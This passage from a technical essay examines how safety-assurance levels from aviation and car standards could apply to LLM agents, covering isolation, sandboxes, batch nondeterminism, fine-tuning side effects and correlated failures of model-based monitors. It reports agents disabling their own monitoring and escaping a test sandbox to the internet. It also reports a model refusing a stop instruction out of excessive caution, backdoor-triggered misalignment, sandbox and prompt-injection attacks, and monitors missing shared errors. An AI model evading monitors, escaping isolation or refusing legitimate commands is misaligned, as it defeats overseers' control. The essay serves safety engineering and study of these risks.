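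Developers of general models can't restrict the task in this way, because their customers choose the applications. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that these developers carry out the full safety process for some representative applications. This would test whether the developers' assurance methods are adequate, but would leave every other application ungraded.

### Grading the deployment

Another reply is that engineers can grade each deployment instead of the model, just as aviation regulators assess software only in its role on an aircraft. The company hosting the deployment knows its own tools, customers and databases, so it can assign levels even though the model's developer cannot.

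Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) show in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* that a deployer still can't control whether a model will follow an instruction or how quickly it will respond. They tested Talk2Drive, an open-source system in which a language model turns a driver's spoken request into a command for the car. They gave four models the same 30 requests, divided equally among motorway, junction and parking scenarios. One model refused an instruction to stop. Some models responded in under 0.1 seconds, but some of the more capable ones took many seconds, and a car at motorway speed travels about 30 metres every second.

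The experiment was designed to show that such failures can occur, not to measure how often they do. Feakins and colleagues connect the refusal to excessive caution, which arises in the model's general training. A car maker can discover this problem in its own tests, but it did not control the training and may be unable to correct the cause. It can choose another model or add a conventional stop button. Grading the deployment therefore establishes which hazards matter, but it does not provide the missing evidence about the model.

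Grading each deployment separately also misses harm that adds up across them. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that minor risks may become intolerable when replicated on a vast scale. Suppose 10,000 companies use the same model for customer support, and an update makes it close urgent tickets by mistake. Each company may have correctly graded a delay of a few hours as minor, but no company's analysis covers a delay at all 10,000 on the same morning.

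### Assuming the worst of each permission

Engineers can avoid predicting the agent's tasks by grading its permissions instead. For each permission, they ask what the worst credible misuse would be, whoever or whatever caused it. If the office assistant can write to the payroll program, that permission is equally dangerous whatever task the assistant is doing, even tidying a spreadsheet. Similarly, nuclear engineers design a plant to withstand the largest credible tsunami without predicting when one will come.

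This is the best answer to the hazard-analysis objection because it requires only a list of permissions and what they can affect. Unrestricted command-line access would require a very high assurance level, which no current model could be shown to meet. The company would then have to restrict the access, place an assured guard in front of it, or knowingly accept the risk. That would be useful even though the model itself remained ungraded.

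The method works less well for permissions whose harm depends on other people. An agent allowed to delete one database can at worst destroy that database, but an email could persuade its reader to do almost anything within the reader's power. If engineers count every such action, every agent that can write to people needs the top assurance level. Otherwise they must decide which reactions are credible, the kind of judgement Boeing's experts made when they considered repeated MCAS activations and dismissed the danger. Grading permissions one at a time also misses dangerous combinations of tools.

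### Using STPA before assigning levels

STPA addresses those combinations, and engineers could use it to find hazards before they assign any levels. For MCAS, it would have led analysts to ask what happens if the function pushes the nose down when the angle is not steep, or does so again after the pilot's correction. They might still have reached the wrong answer, since Boeing did consider repetition. But they would also have had to ask why MCAS might act wrongly, which leads to its only source of information, the single sensor.

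The method produces constraints on behaviour, such as "never restart a server while it is moving data", but does not assign levels. Engineers can give each constraint a level based on the loss it prevents, then give the same level to the parts that enforce it. This answers much of Leveson's objection, because the levels then depend on how the parts interact rather than on each part in isolation.

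STPA still needs a description of how each controller behaves and how it models the process it controls. Analysts can write this description for a gateway, and can interview a pilot or a support engineer to get one. For a language model, they can write down what it should infer from a ticket, but not everything it might infer. They also need to draw the control diagram before the agent starts work. An agent that can install software, open accounts or recruit other agents may change the control structure during a task, and the levels derived from the diagram would then no longer match the system.

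## Whether an agent's parts can be isolated from one another

A guard needs isolation so that the agent cannot tamper with it, and a model that has met an assurance level needs isolation so that changes to other components do not invalidate that level. ISO 26262's three groups of interference faults (memory, exchange of information, and timing) each have a counterpart in an agent. All of a model's functions also use the same weights, which is a problem that ISO 26262, as a car standard, had no reason to consider.

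### Memory and permissions

In a car, a memory protection unit stops a QM program from overwriting the stored brake pressure value. An agent's tools can do comparable damage by overwriting a settings file, reading a stored password or editing notes about another customer. Operating systems can prevent much of this by giving each process its own memory. Sandboxes and separate credentials restrict the tools further, and all of these limits apply whatever the model outputs.

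Pirch and colleagues tested how well four open-source agents use such methods. OpenClaw offers the most features, IronClaw is designed with security as the priority, Nanobot has a deliberately small core, and NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a restricted container. The researchers installed each agent in a virtual machine and tried up to 16 attacks, restoring a clean copy before each one. They detected the results by monitoring operating system events rather than relying on the agent's own account. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

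| What the attack tested | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over how tools run | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation between users and between add-ons | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sandbox | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Limits on messages and web access | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Protection of logs and security audits | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
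| **Successful attacks** | **16 of 16** | **7 of 12** | **7 of 15** | **11 of 16** |

Sandboxes worked well against these attacks. All five succeeded against OpenClaw, which does not use a sandbox by default, but only 2 of 15 attempts succeeded against the other three agents. One of those two changed IronClaw's configuration, and the other extracted NemoClaw's standing instructions. Pirch and colleagues attribute both to minor mistakes, which developers can correct.

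Separation between users and between add-ons was much worse. Against the same three agents, 11 of 13 attacks of this kind succeeded. All four agents let one user extract another's data, and attackers could make all four message outsiders, although the agents were designed only to reply. Nanobot's core loop has fewer than 6,000 lines of code, which makes it easier to review but did not prevent either attack.

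Most of the IronClaw attacks still worked when the researchers repeated them with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5, though some needed different wording. This fits their view that the weaknesses are in the software around the model. They also found that all four agents check file access at the same privilege level at which they process input. An operating system would put this check in its kernel, where a flaw in an ordinary program could not affect it.

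These results don't show that a sandbox deserves level C or D, because the researchers used mostly default settings and direct attacks and left out long chains of exploits. A capable agent may assemble such a chain itself, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they reached the internet from their isolated test environment.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company has since built network controls intended to stop any single compromised workload or supporting service from opening a route to the internet by itself. Aviation safety rules apply the same principle in requiring that no single failure cause a catastrophe. OpenAI is also investing in automated tests in which its models continuously attack these boundaries.

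### Keeping monitors out of the agent's reach

Isolation also has to protect the components that watch the agent. In October 2026, as ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened their own safety monitoring while carrying out routine tasks. Preventing this through isolation would have required at least four things:

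- **Separate credentials.** The agent's keys must not allow changes to the monitor's code, its settings or the channel that carries its alerts.
- **A separate location.** A coding agent needs permission to edit the program it is working on, so a monitor built into that program is within its reach. The monitor should observe the agent from the tool gateway or from the server that runs the model.
- **Separate consent.** Changing the monitoring should require a person's approval of that specific change. Otherwise, the agent may read a general instruction as permission.
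- **Detection of silence.** The monitor should send a regular signal, and the gateway should stop the agent when the signal stops.

All four use conventional software, so developers could build them to a high assurance level today. With the last one, a fault in the monitor would stop a healthy agent, which is acceptable for support tickets but not for the hospital servers. The FAA's rule on lost warnings is also relevant, because an agent that can switch off its monitor makes such a loss much more likely.

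### The shared context

A flight control program can reject an impossible airspeed that arrives through a port. A language model has no equivalent test, because almost any sentence is a legitimate input and nobody can verify the model's response to all of them.

The car industry's message checks don't help either, because a log line that an attacker wrote passes them and still contains the attacker's instruction.

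All four agents that Pirch and colleagues studied put trusted and untrusted text into one context. Tool results accumulate there, so the output of one tool can influence how the model uses the next. The researchers compare this to programs that share memory without process isolation. They found no deliberate attempt to separate the results. Some separation happens by accident when an agent summarises a context that has grown too long, but the summary can carry injected text into the agent's lasting memory.

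Under the standards, components that share a resource without isolation must all meet the highest level required of any of them. Suppose the support agent's model could delete databases without a guard. The context would then be part of a level D function, and so would everything that writes to it, including the log reader, the notes from earlier tickets and the tickets themselves. Strangers write the tickets, so nobody can develop them to ASIL D. The company must therefore either keep the tickets out of the context in which the model decides on deletions, or make sure that nothing in that context can authorise a deletion.

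*LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls the underlying weakness "instruction boundary collapse", the failure to separate commands from data. The paper sorts threats to agents into 17 families and identifies this collapse as the main mechanism in two of them, indirect prompt injection and jailbreaking (talking a model out of its restrictions). The collapse also worsens two others, failures in calling tools and the spread of malicious information between agents. The remaining 13 families have other causes, such as faulty reasoning, so guards would still have much to do even if commands and data were perfectly separated.

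Jing and colleagues organise the research on isolation around five boundaries:

| Boundary | What should stay separate | How the support agent could lose it |
|---|---|---|
| User and agent | A user's request and the authority of the standing instructions | A ticket presents itself as company policy |
| Agent and tool | A tool's output and control over the agent | A tool's description tells the model to prefer it to all others |
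| Agent and execution | A decision and its effects | The scaffold restarts a server as soon as the model requests it |
| Agent and agent | One agent's message and another's instructions | A billing agent forwards a customer's text as its own request |
| System and environment | The agent system and outside content | A visitor plants a sentence in the server logs |

They classify each failure by the boundary where isolation first broke, even if the harm appeared elsewhere. If a planted log line leads to a needless restart, the failure belongs to the boundary between system and environment, although the damage occurred at execution. This helps engineers find the cause. For grading, it matters more that designers can enforce the boundary between agent and execution entirely in conventional code, whereas text that crosses any of the other four boundaries normally ends up in the same context.

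The survey also identifies routes that a designer might overlook. A model reads tool descriptions before it calls any tool, so a malicious description can influence it even if the tool never runs. Memory can preserve a user's influence after the conversation ends, so a note saved from a ticket should be labeled with its source.

Filters and training against prompt injection often look strong against a fixed list of attacks but do much worse when attackers adapt to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks that defeated all 12 published defences it examined, most with a success rate above 90%. Jing and colleagues likewise conclude that the boundary between user and agent is vulnerable under repeated, adaptive pressure, and that many systems look safer in single exchanges than in realistic sessions. Such defences can reduce incidents, but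 a grader can't treat them as partitions.

Separating the contexts themselves is more promising. Pirch and colleagues propose giving each tool call its own context, containing only the data it needs, with explicit inputs and outputs. CaMeL and FIDES implement related ideas. A simpler measure for the support agent would be to start every ticket with a fresh context and credentials for only that customer's servers. A malicious ticket could still mislead the model, but it couldn't give the model access to other customers' data.

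This is a drawback when useful information spans several tickets. If 40 customers report slow shops within ten minutes, the agent ought to suspect a common fault. The scaffold could pass it the number 40 and the name of the affected data centre, which leaves almost no room for a hidden instruction. It should not pass the text of the other 39 tickets.

### Timing and shared hardware

Some timing interference between tickets is ordinary. A customer who attaches a 500-page document may use up the company's hourly allowance of model calls and delay urgent tickets. The scaffold can prevent this by giving each customer a separate allowance and limiting steps and running time.

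Shared hardware can also affect the content of a model's answers. A server usually processes requests from many users together, in a batch, to make better use of its graphics processors (GPUs). The number of requests in the batch can change the order in which a GPU adds numbers, which can change the result because the GPU rounds after each step.

Suppose a processor keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds them from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 each time and ends with 100. If it adds them in two pairs, it gets 100 from the first and 0.8 from the second, and rounds the total of 100.8 to 101. GPU routines switch between such methods depending on batch size. They split each sum when there are few requests, so that more of the processor has work to do, but may assign each sum to a single unit when there are many.

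In September 2025, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* demonstrated the effect by asking an open model, Qwen3-235B, the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. The model was set to choose the most probable token at every step, so its responses should have been identical, but it gave 80 different ones. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 went on to give Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and the other 8 as New York City.

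Processing a request in a batch with other users' requests can change its answer, but Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-42* that the values in those other requests play no part in this. Batching only changes the order of the calculation, so no private data leaks between users this way. The differences are usually too small to change the chosen token, but they can do so when two candidates are nearly tied, and one changed token can alter the rest of the answer. When the researchers ran 350 requests one at a time and again in changing batches, the answers typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference almost none of the tokens matched at the same position.

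For the support agent, the near-tie might be between restarting a server and asking an engineer. The model could ask an engineer when the company tests it at night, then restart the server when the same ticket arrives at noon. This would violate the testable version of Rushby's partitioning standard, which requires a program to behave the same whatever its neighbours do.

The remedy is to use batch-invariant routines, which always add numbers in the same order. A routine is batch-invariant if a given request gets the same result in any batch, whatever the batch's size and the request's position in it. When Thinking Machines used such routines, all 1,000 of its answers were identical.

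Later tests show that this does not yet work for every model. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, processed the same prompts in different batches and counted how often the model's scores for all possible next tokens matched to the last bit. They used vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, and Vosti, a server they designed so that they could prove it deterministic. FlashAttention 3 and Triton are two implementations of a central part of the calculation:

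| Server | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default mode | 177 of 296 | 70 of 296 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant mode, FlashAttention 3 | 296 of 296 | 193 of 296 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant mode, Triton | 296 of 296 | 242 of 296 |
| Vosti | 296 of 296 | 296 of 296 |

The test is strict because most differences in the last bit would never change a word. But it shows that evidence of isolation for one model doesn't transfer to another on the same server. Servers also vary in how they divide long prompts and reuse earlier work. In these tests, vLLM's batch-invariant mode had mismatches of that kind with Gemma too.

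Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. Its guarantee depends mainly on two proofs. One shows that scheduling and stored results never change what a request's calculation receives, and the other that the chosen GPU routines perform the same operations in the same order. The proofs rely on some unverified parts, such as the compiler. They also do not show that the model's answers are correct or arrive on time, so a busy server can still delay an urgent ticket.

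Isolation reduces speed in agent systems, as it does in aviation. In one test by Gond and colleagues, a server handling 11 ordinary requests produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed a reproducible answer, the server had to use batch-invariant routines for all of them, and the total fell to 415. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports losses of up to 74%.

Both teams found ways to reduce the slowdown. They noticed that most fast routines are already position-invariant, so a request's result doesn't depend on its place in the batch as long as the batch size stays the same. Zhao and colleagues therefore process each new prompt alone, then generate answers in batches of a fixed size, filling empty places with dummy entries. ARINC 653 similarly reserves a time window for a partition whether or not the partition uses it. One step of generation took 19.4 milliseconds with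 ordinary routines, 88.4 with batch-invariant ones and 32.6 with the fixed batch. Gond and colleagues instead generate text at full speed, recheck it in blocks of a fixed size, and regenerate it from the first token that differs. Only the requests that need reproducible answers require this extra work.

How much batch effects matter depends on what the company wants to claim. A failure rate measured over thousands of tickets under realistic load already includes them. Many agents also choose tokens partly at random, which causes far more variation than rounding does. But batch effects undermine a claim that the agent will repeat a tested answer, and they make it harder to reproduce a wrong decision after an incident. A deterministic server supports that claim for only one configuration. Zhao and colleagues exclude changes of hardware, routines or number format from their guarantee, and a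 company that rents its model may not be told about such changes.

### Inside one model

Engineers may also want to assign different assurance levels to different functions of one model. The support agent's model decides when to restart servers and also writes polite emails. Conventional software could run these functions as two programs in separate partitions, but in a language model both use the same weights, and no memory address separates them.

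Training shows the consequence most clearly. Suppose the company trains the model further on examples of good emails. Let *L*ₑ measure the model's error on emails and *L*ᵣ its error on restart decisions. A small training step of size *η* moves the weights in the direction that reduces *L*ₑ fastest, and changes the other error by approximately

Δ*L*ᵣ ≈ −*η* ∇*L*ₑ · ∇*L*ᵣ.

The two gradients, ∇*L*ₑ and ∇*L*ᵣ, show how each error changes with each weight. To this approximation, restart decisions stay unaffected only if the dot product of the gradients is zero. If it is negative, every improvement in the emails makes the restart decisions worse. Developers can calculate the dot product for examples they have, but not for every ticket customers may write.

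Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior much more than the training examples would suggest. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight questions chosen to reveal the effect, it gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. On a wider set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

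Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The flawed code alone therefore wasn't enough to cause the change, and the apparent intention behind it seems to have mattered. A reviewer could not have predicted this by checking which functions the training examples covered.

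The researchers also trained models to write flawed code only when a certain marker appeared in the prompt. Without the marker, these models gave misaligned answers less than 0.1% of the time, so a company that tested one without it would have found almost nothing wrong. When the marker was present, the rate on the main questions was around 50%.

These experiments show that nothing in the model prevents the effects of training from spreading between functions. They used deliberately bad examples and, for the highest rates, selected questions, so they don't imply that training on polite emails will corrupt the support agent. Under the standards' rule for components that are not isolated, the whole model therefore needs the assurance level of its most critical function, and any further training requires new evidence about every function that has a level.

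Adapters, which are small add-on sets of weights, solve part of this problem. The developer trains only the adapter and leaves the original weights alone, so removing the adapter restores the earlier model exactly. But an active adapter can affect every function. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced broad misalignment with a single adapter of the smallest possible rank. The company could load an email adapter only for calls that write emails and use the original model for restart decisions. The boundary would then be in the scaffold, which chooses the weights for each call.

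### Attempts to build boundaries into models

Researchers have tried to build boundaries into the model itself. ASIDE, by Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), aims to separate instructions from data. A language model normally turns each token into the same list of numbers wherever the token came from. ASIDE rotates this list by 90 degrees if the token belongs to data, taking the numbers in pairs and turning each pair (*a*, *b*) into (−*b*, *a*). The word "delete" in a ticket then reaches the model's first layer as a different list of numbers from the same word in the standing instructions.

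The developers must train the model to use this difference. In the researchers' tests, ASIDE models separated instructions from data better than ordinary models and resisted prompt injection better, even without safety training. The rotation adds no weights, and the models' general performance stayed about the same.

ASIDE gives the model a reliable label but, unlike a parameterised query, does not enforce the separation. The rotated tokens pass through the same layers as all the others, and a later layer could still process them as commands. The scaffold also has to mark the right text as data, so the code that does this would need its own assurance level.

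Gradient routing tries to separate capabilities instead. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, let developers decide which weights each training example may change. For an example with gradient *g*, the training step becomes

*w* ← *w* − *η* (*m* ⊙ *g*),

where *m* is a mask of zeros and ones and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A weight with a zero in the mask does not change. If developers send all examples about a dangerous subject to one region of the network, they can later delete that region and much of the model's knowledge of the subject with it.

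The labels don't have to be perfect, because a region that has begun to specialise tends to absorb related knowledge from unlabelled examples. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method and used it to remove knowledge of biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. When some labels were wrong, the method removed this knowledge with less damage to the model's other abilities than filtering the training data did. Further training took seven times as many steps to restore the knowledge as it did after a common method of removing knowledge from models that are already trained.

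This is the closest existing technique to what EASA asks for, which is that applicants be ready to deactivate the unused functions of bought-in models. A supplier could sell the hosting company a version of the model without the region for writing exploits. But the evidence only measures how hard the ability is to restore, which does not prove it is gone, and it comes from models far smaller than those that run agents. The developer also has to choose which subject to isolate before training.

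Gradient routing would help less with functions the agent needs. While a region is active, its output mixes with everything else in the network, so it can still affect other functions. Restart decisions and emails also both depend on understanding what a customer has written. Both functions would rely on the same region if developers put that understanding in one place, and training it twice in separate regions that never exchanged data would in effect mean building two models.

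Using two models is more practical. If one model reads tickets and another writes emails, with separate weights, contexts and credentials, the company can retrain one without changing the other. This separation provides freedom from interference, but it does not show that the models are independent, because they can still make the same mistakes.

### Which boundaries hold

A system can contain components of different levels only where the boundary between them holds against the faults that matter. By that test, an agent's boundaries fall into three groups:

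| Strength | Boundaries | Consequence for grading |
|---|---|---|
| Can hold, given evidence about the code that enforces them | Separate processes and credentials; sandboxes; a monitor outside the agent's reach; separate contexts for separate customers; batch-invariant calculation on a verified server | Parts on either side can have different levels |
| Hold only statistically | Training against prompt injection; filters; ASIDE; removal of capabilities by gradient routing | The boundary can reduce ordinary errors but cannot justify a lower level for a part that an attacker can influence |
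| Do not exist in current models | Between pieces of text in one ordinary context; between functions that share weights | Everything on both sides needs the highest level among them |

A boundary in the top row can still fail in practice, as the sandbox mistakes in IronClaw and NemoClaw show, but engineers can find such a mistake, correct it and check that it is gone. For a boundary in the middle row, they can only measure how often it fails against the attacks they have tried, and that measurement is out of date once someone invents a better attack.

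Designers can often replace a weak boundary with a strong one by moving it out of the model, giving two functions separate models or two sources of text separate contexts. This fails when a single decision depends on both sources. To diagnose a slow shop, the support agent has to read the customer's complaint and the server logs together, and no partition can keep them apart while the model compares them. The company can run that comparison at QM and have a graded guard check the model's next action before it is carried out.

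## Whether models that check other models fail independently

An agent and its monitor can run on separate models, with separate contexts and credentials, and still make the same mistake on the same ticket. The rules for lowering assurance levels in both industries depend on such joint failures being rare. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give the usual calculation, which they call simplistic. If two components each fail once in 10,000 demands (occasions on which they must act correctly) and their failures are independent, both fail on the same demand once in 100 million.

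Without the assumption of independence, the calculation becomes

P(both fail) = P(agent fails) × P(monitor fails, given that the agent has failed).

Suppose an agent and its monitor each fail once in 10,000 demands. If their failures were independent, both would fail together once in 100 million demands. But if the monitor misses one in ten of the cases that the agent gets wrong, joint failures occur once in 100,000 demands, a thousand times as often. Testing the monitor by itself would not reveal the problem, because its overall failure rate would be the same in both cases.

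### Programs written separately

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models, in n-version programming, where a system runs separately written versions of a program and uses the majority output. Some advocates assumed that versions written independently would also fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

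Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads simulated radar reflections, checks them against 15 geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared 241 output values per input with those of a reference program.

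The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. If the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, and on two of these inputs eight versions failed at once. Shared teaching can't explain these joint failures, because the common faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed each involved versions from both universities. In one fault, programmers checked whether three points lie on a line by testing whether the angle between them was zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line.

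People can make matching mistakes without communicating because some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee had analysed this effect in 1985. If *d* is the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on a given input, then the probability that two versions both fail on a random input is

average of *d*² = (average of *d*)² + variance of *d*.

Multiplying two models' error rates leaves out the variance in difficulty across inputs, so it gives the right joint error rate only if every input is equally hard. Suppose 1% of tickets are hard, and two models each get half of these and one in 1,000 of the others wrong. Each model's overall error rate is about 0.6%, so multiplying the rates predicts 36 joint errors per million tickets. The true figure is about 2,500, even if neither model's result on a given ticket affects the other's.

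Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of n-version programming, and several of his former students objected to the experiment. They blamed the result on a casual development process, student programmers and too little testing. They also pointed to a UCLA study of six versions. Developers in that study removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

Knight and Leveson reply in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA study counted identical faults but did not report testing whether failures coincided. In their own experiment, quite different faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of the code, caused programs to fail on the same input. The UCLA specification also prescribed algorithms in detail, which left less room for diversity. A NASA experiment with 20 versions from four universities later confirmed that failures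 were not independent. The use of students remains a limitation, although one participant with more than ten years of professional experience made faults that caused failures on the same inputs as the faults of a student with no such experience.

Voting among three versions still cut the failure rate by a factor of about 17, from about 0.07% of inputs for a single version to about 0.004%. Under independence, the published failure counts imply a factor of more than 600. Knight and Leveson therefore did not reject n-version programming, but warned against calculating its reliability as if failures were independent. Butler and Finelli add in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical systems need.

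Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used the original specification and 69 combinations of agent product, model and programming language, of which 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Of these programs, 27 never failed on a million inputs. If the programs had failed independently, at least two would have been expected to fail on the same input 115 times, but this happened 429 times. Many programs made the same mistake when deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. They used the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

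Majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and Ron and colleagues conclude that the method is useful despite the correlation. Much of the gain came from outvoting a single bad program that had caused more than half of all the individual failures. Voting removed the isolated mistakes but almost none of the shared ones, so 68% of the possible groups of three never failed, while the rest failed about 416 times each on average, close to the maximum of 419.

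*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader experiment with similar results. It used solutions to 224 programming problems from 12 models in five languages. After the researchers discarded solutions that failed three basic tests, voting among five raised reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independence would have allowed. When all five solutions came from the same model, the share fell to 24%. Asking for unconventional solutions made almost no difference, and failures coincided more strongly on edge cases such as maximum input sizes. A company that wants separate authors for its deletion guard and the guard's tests should therefore not count two sessions with one coding model as two authors.

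### A guard that may be perfect

For some conventional guards, engineers can avoid the question of whether failures are independent. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) considers a system with two components, either of which can make it safe. The primary component has ordinary faults and a failure rate that engineers can estimate. The other, the guard, is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may have no relevant faults. Rushby's *On the reliability of Monitored Systems* defines perfect software as software that will never fail, however long it operates. He judges failure against the system's critical safety claims, because a written specification may itself be wrong.

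The result follows in three steps:

1. A perfect guard never fails. Both components can therefore fail on the same demand only if the primary fails and the guard is imperfect.
2. Whether the guard is imperfect is already settled before any demand arrives. If engineers know the primary's failure rate, learning that the guard has a fault does not change the chance that the primary fails on a random demand.
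3. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied, which gives P(both fail) ≤ P(primary fails) × P(guard is imperfect).

The bound doesn't rely on the usual assumption that the guard and the primary fail independently. It holds no matter how often an imperfect guard fails, or on which demands, because it allows for the worst case, in which an imperfect guard fails every time the primary does.

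Suppose the support agent's model requests a wrong deletion on one ticket in 1,000, and engineers are 99% confident that the deletion guard has no relevant fault. Wrong deletions then get through on at most one ticket in 100,000. If an attacker can make the model request a wrong deletion at will, the request rate can reach 100%, and the bound rises to one ticket in 100. The case for safety against attackers therefore depends entirely on the evidence about the guard.

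One kind of dependence remains because the same doubt may affect engineers' estimates of both probabilities. Suppose they think a project is equally likely to have been run well or badly. A well-run project would give a primary failure rate of 0.0001 and a 1% chance of an imperfect guard, while a badly run one would give 0.001 and 10%. Multiplying the averages gives a bound of about 30 joint failures per million demands, but averaging the two products gives about 50. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative Reasoning about the Probability of Failure on Demand*, derive more cautious bounds for when engineers cannot say how their doubts are linked.

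This result doesn't help when the monitor is a language model, because the model is known to make mistakes and so the probability that it is imperfect is 1. The bound then equals the primary's failure rate, and the monitor earns no credit. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the reasoning to a "quasi-perfect" monitor, whose failure rate is too small to matter in practice. The extension doesn't help with a model that misses mistakes often enough to matter. To claim credit for a model-based monitor, engineers need evidence of how often it misses the mistakes the agent actually makes.

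### Shared mistakes in language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of models' wrong answers. It uses multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's (349 models and 12,032 questions) and Stanford's Helm (71 models and 14,042 questions). When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Helm and 42% on Hugging Face, averaged across pairs. Choosing randomly among the wrong options would give 33% and 13%, respectively.

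Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, but only by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm after allowing for other factors. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. On Helm, a Google model and one from the software company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues found no public evidence of a link between them.

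The comparison with random choice exaggerates the correlation somewhat, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. This matters for finding out whether two models work alike, but less for a company that relies on a monitor, because a mistake that both models make gets through whatever its cause.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity in another way. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right. If each is right on 90% of questions and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81%. Their measure therefore subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone:

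similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The measure also uses the probability each model gives every option, and it counts different wrong answers as disagreement. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers. The trend does not prove that capability causes similarity. But if it continues, companies will rely more on models as monitors while the monitors' mistakes become more like the agents' mistakes.

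In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (September 2026), Tieman and Markou looked for a kind of diversity that predicts fewer shared errors. They collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, then compressed the responses in pairs. Two texts that share many patterns take up much less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. They corrected this measure for patterns due only to how often each character occurs by comparing it with the result for shuffled text.

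Tieman and Markou tested whether the differences between models predicted shared wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. Pairs with more diverse writing shared fewer wrong answers on all ten, after allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The relationship was weak, with an average rank correlation of −0.216, and on six of the benchmarks the interval for the estimate included zero. The excess of shared errors over chance fell from 0.167 in the least diverse pairs to 0.086 in the most diverse, on a scale where 1 is the maximum, so even the most diverse pairs shared more errors than chance would produce. The excess barely fell with diversity of meaning, which they measured separately. They did not test agents with tools, or whether choosing a diverse pair makes a system safer.

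### Models as judges of other models

Shared errors matter most when one model judges another's answer without an answer key. Kim and colleagues simulated this by treating the judge's own answer as correct. A judge then approved a wrong answer whenever it had made the same mistake, so the judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. They also underrated more accurate models, because they rejected right answers to questions they had got wrong themselves.

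Correlated errors could make a judge approve many more of an agent's mistakes. Suppose the agent and judge each err on 10% of questions. The judge also errs on half of the questions that the agent gets wrong, and when both err, they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If the judge approves answers that match its own, it approves 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%, of the agent's mistakes. If its errors were independent and it chose randomly among three wrong options, it would approve about 3%.

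Goel and colleagues asked nine models to judge free-text answers to 8,707 questions without giving them the solutions. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own. Some of this reflects real quality, since good models resemble good judges, but the relationship remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions, with 51% right against the small Qwen model's 41%. Barring models from judging their own work would not have prevented this, because the judge and the smaller Qwen model were different models.

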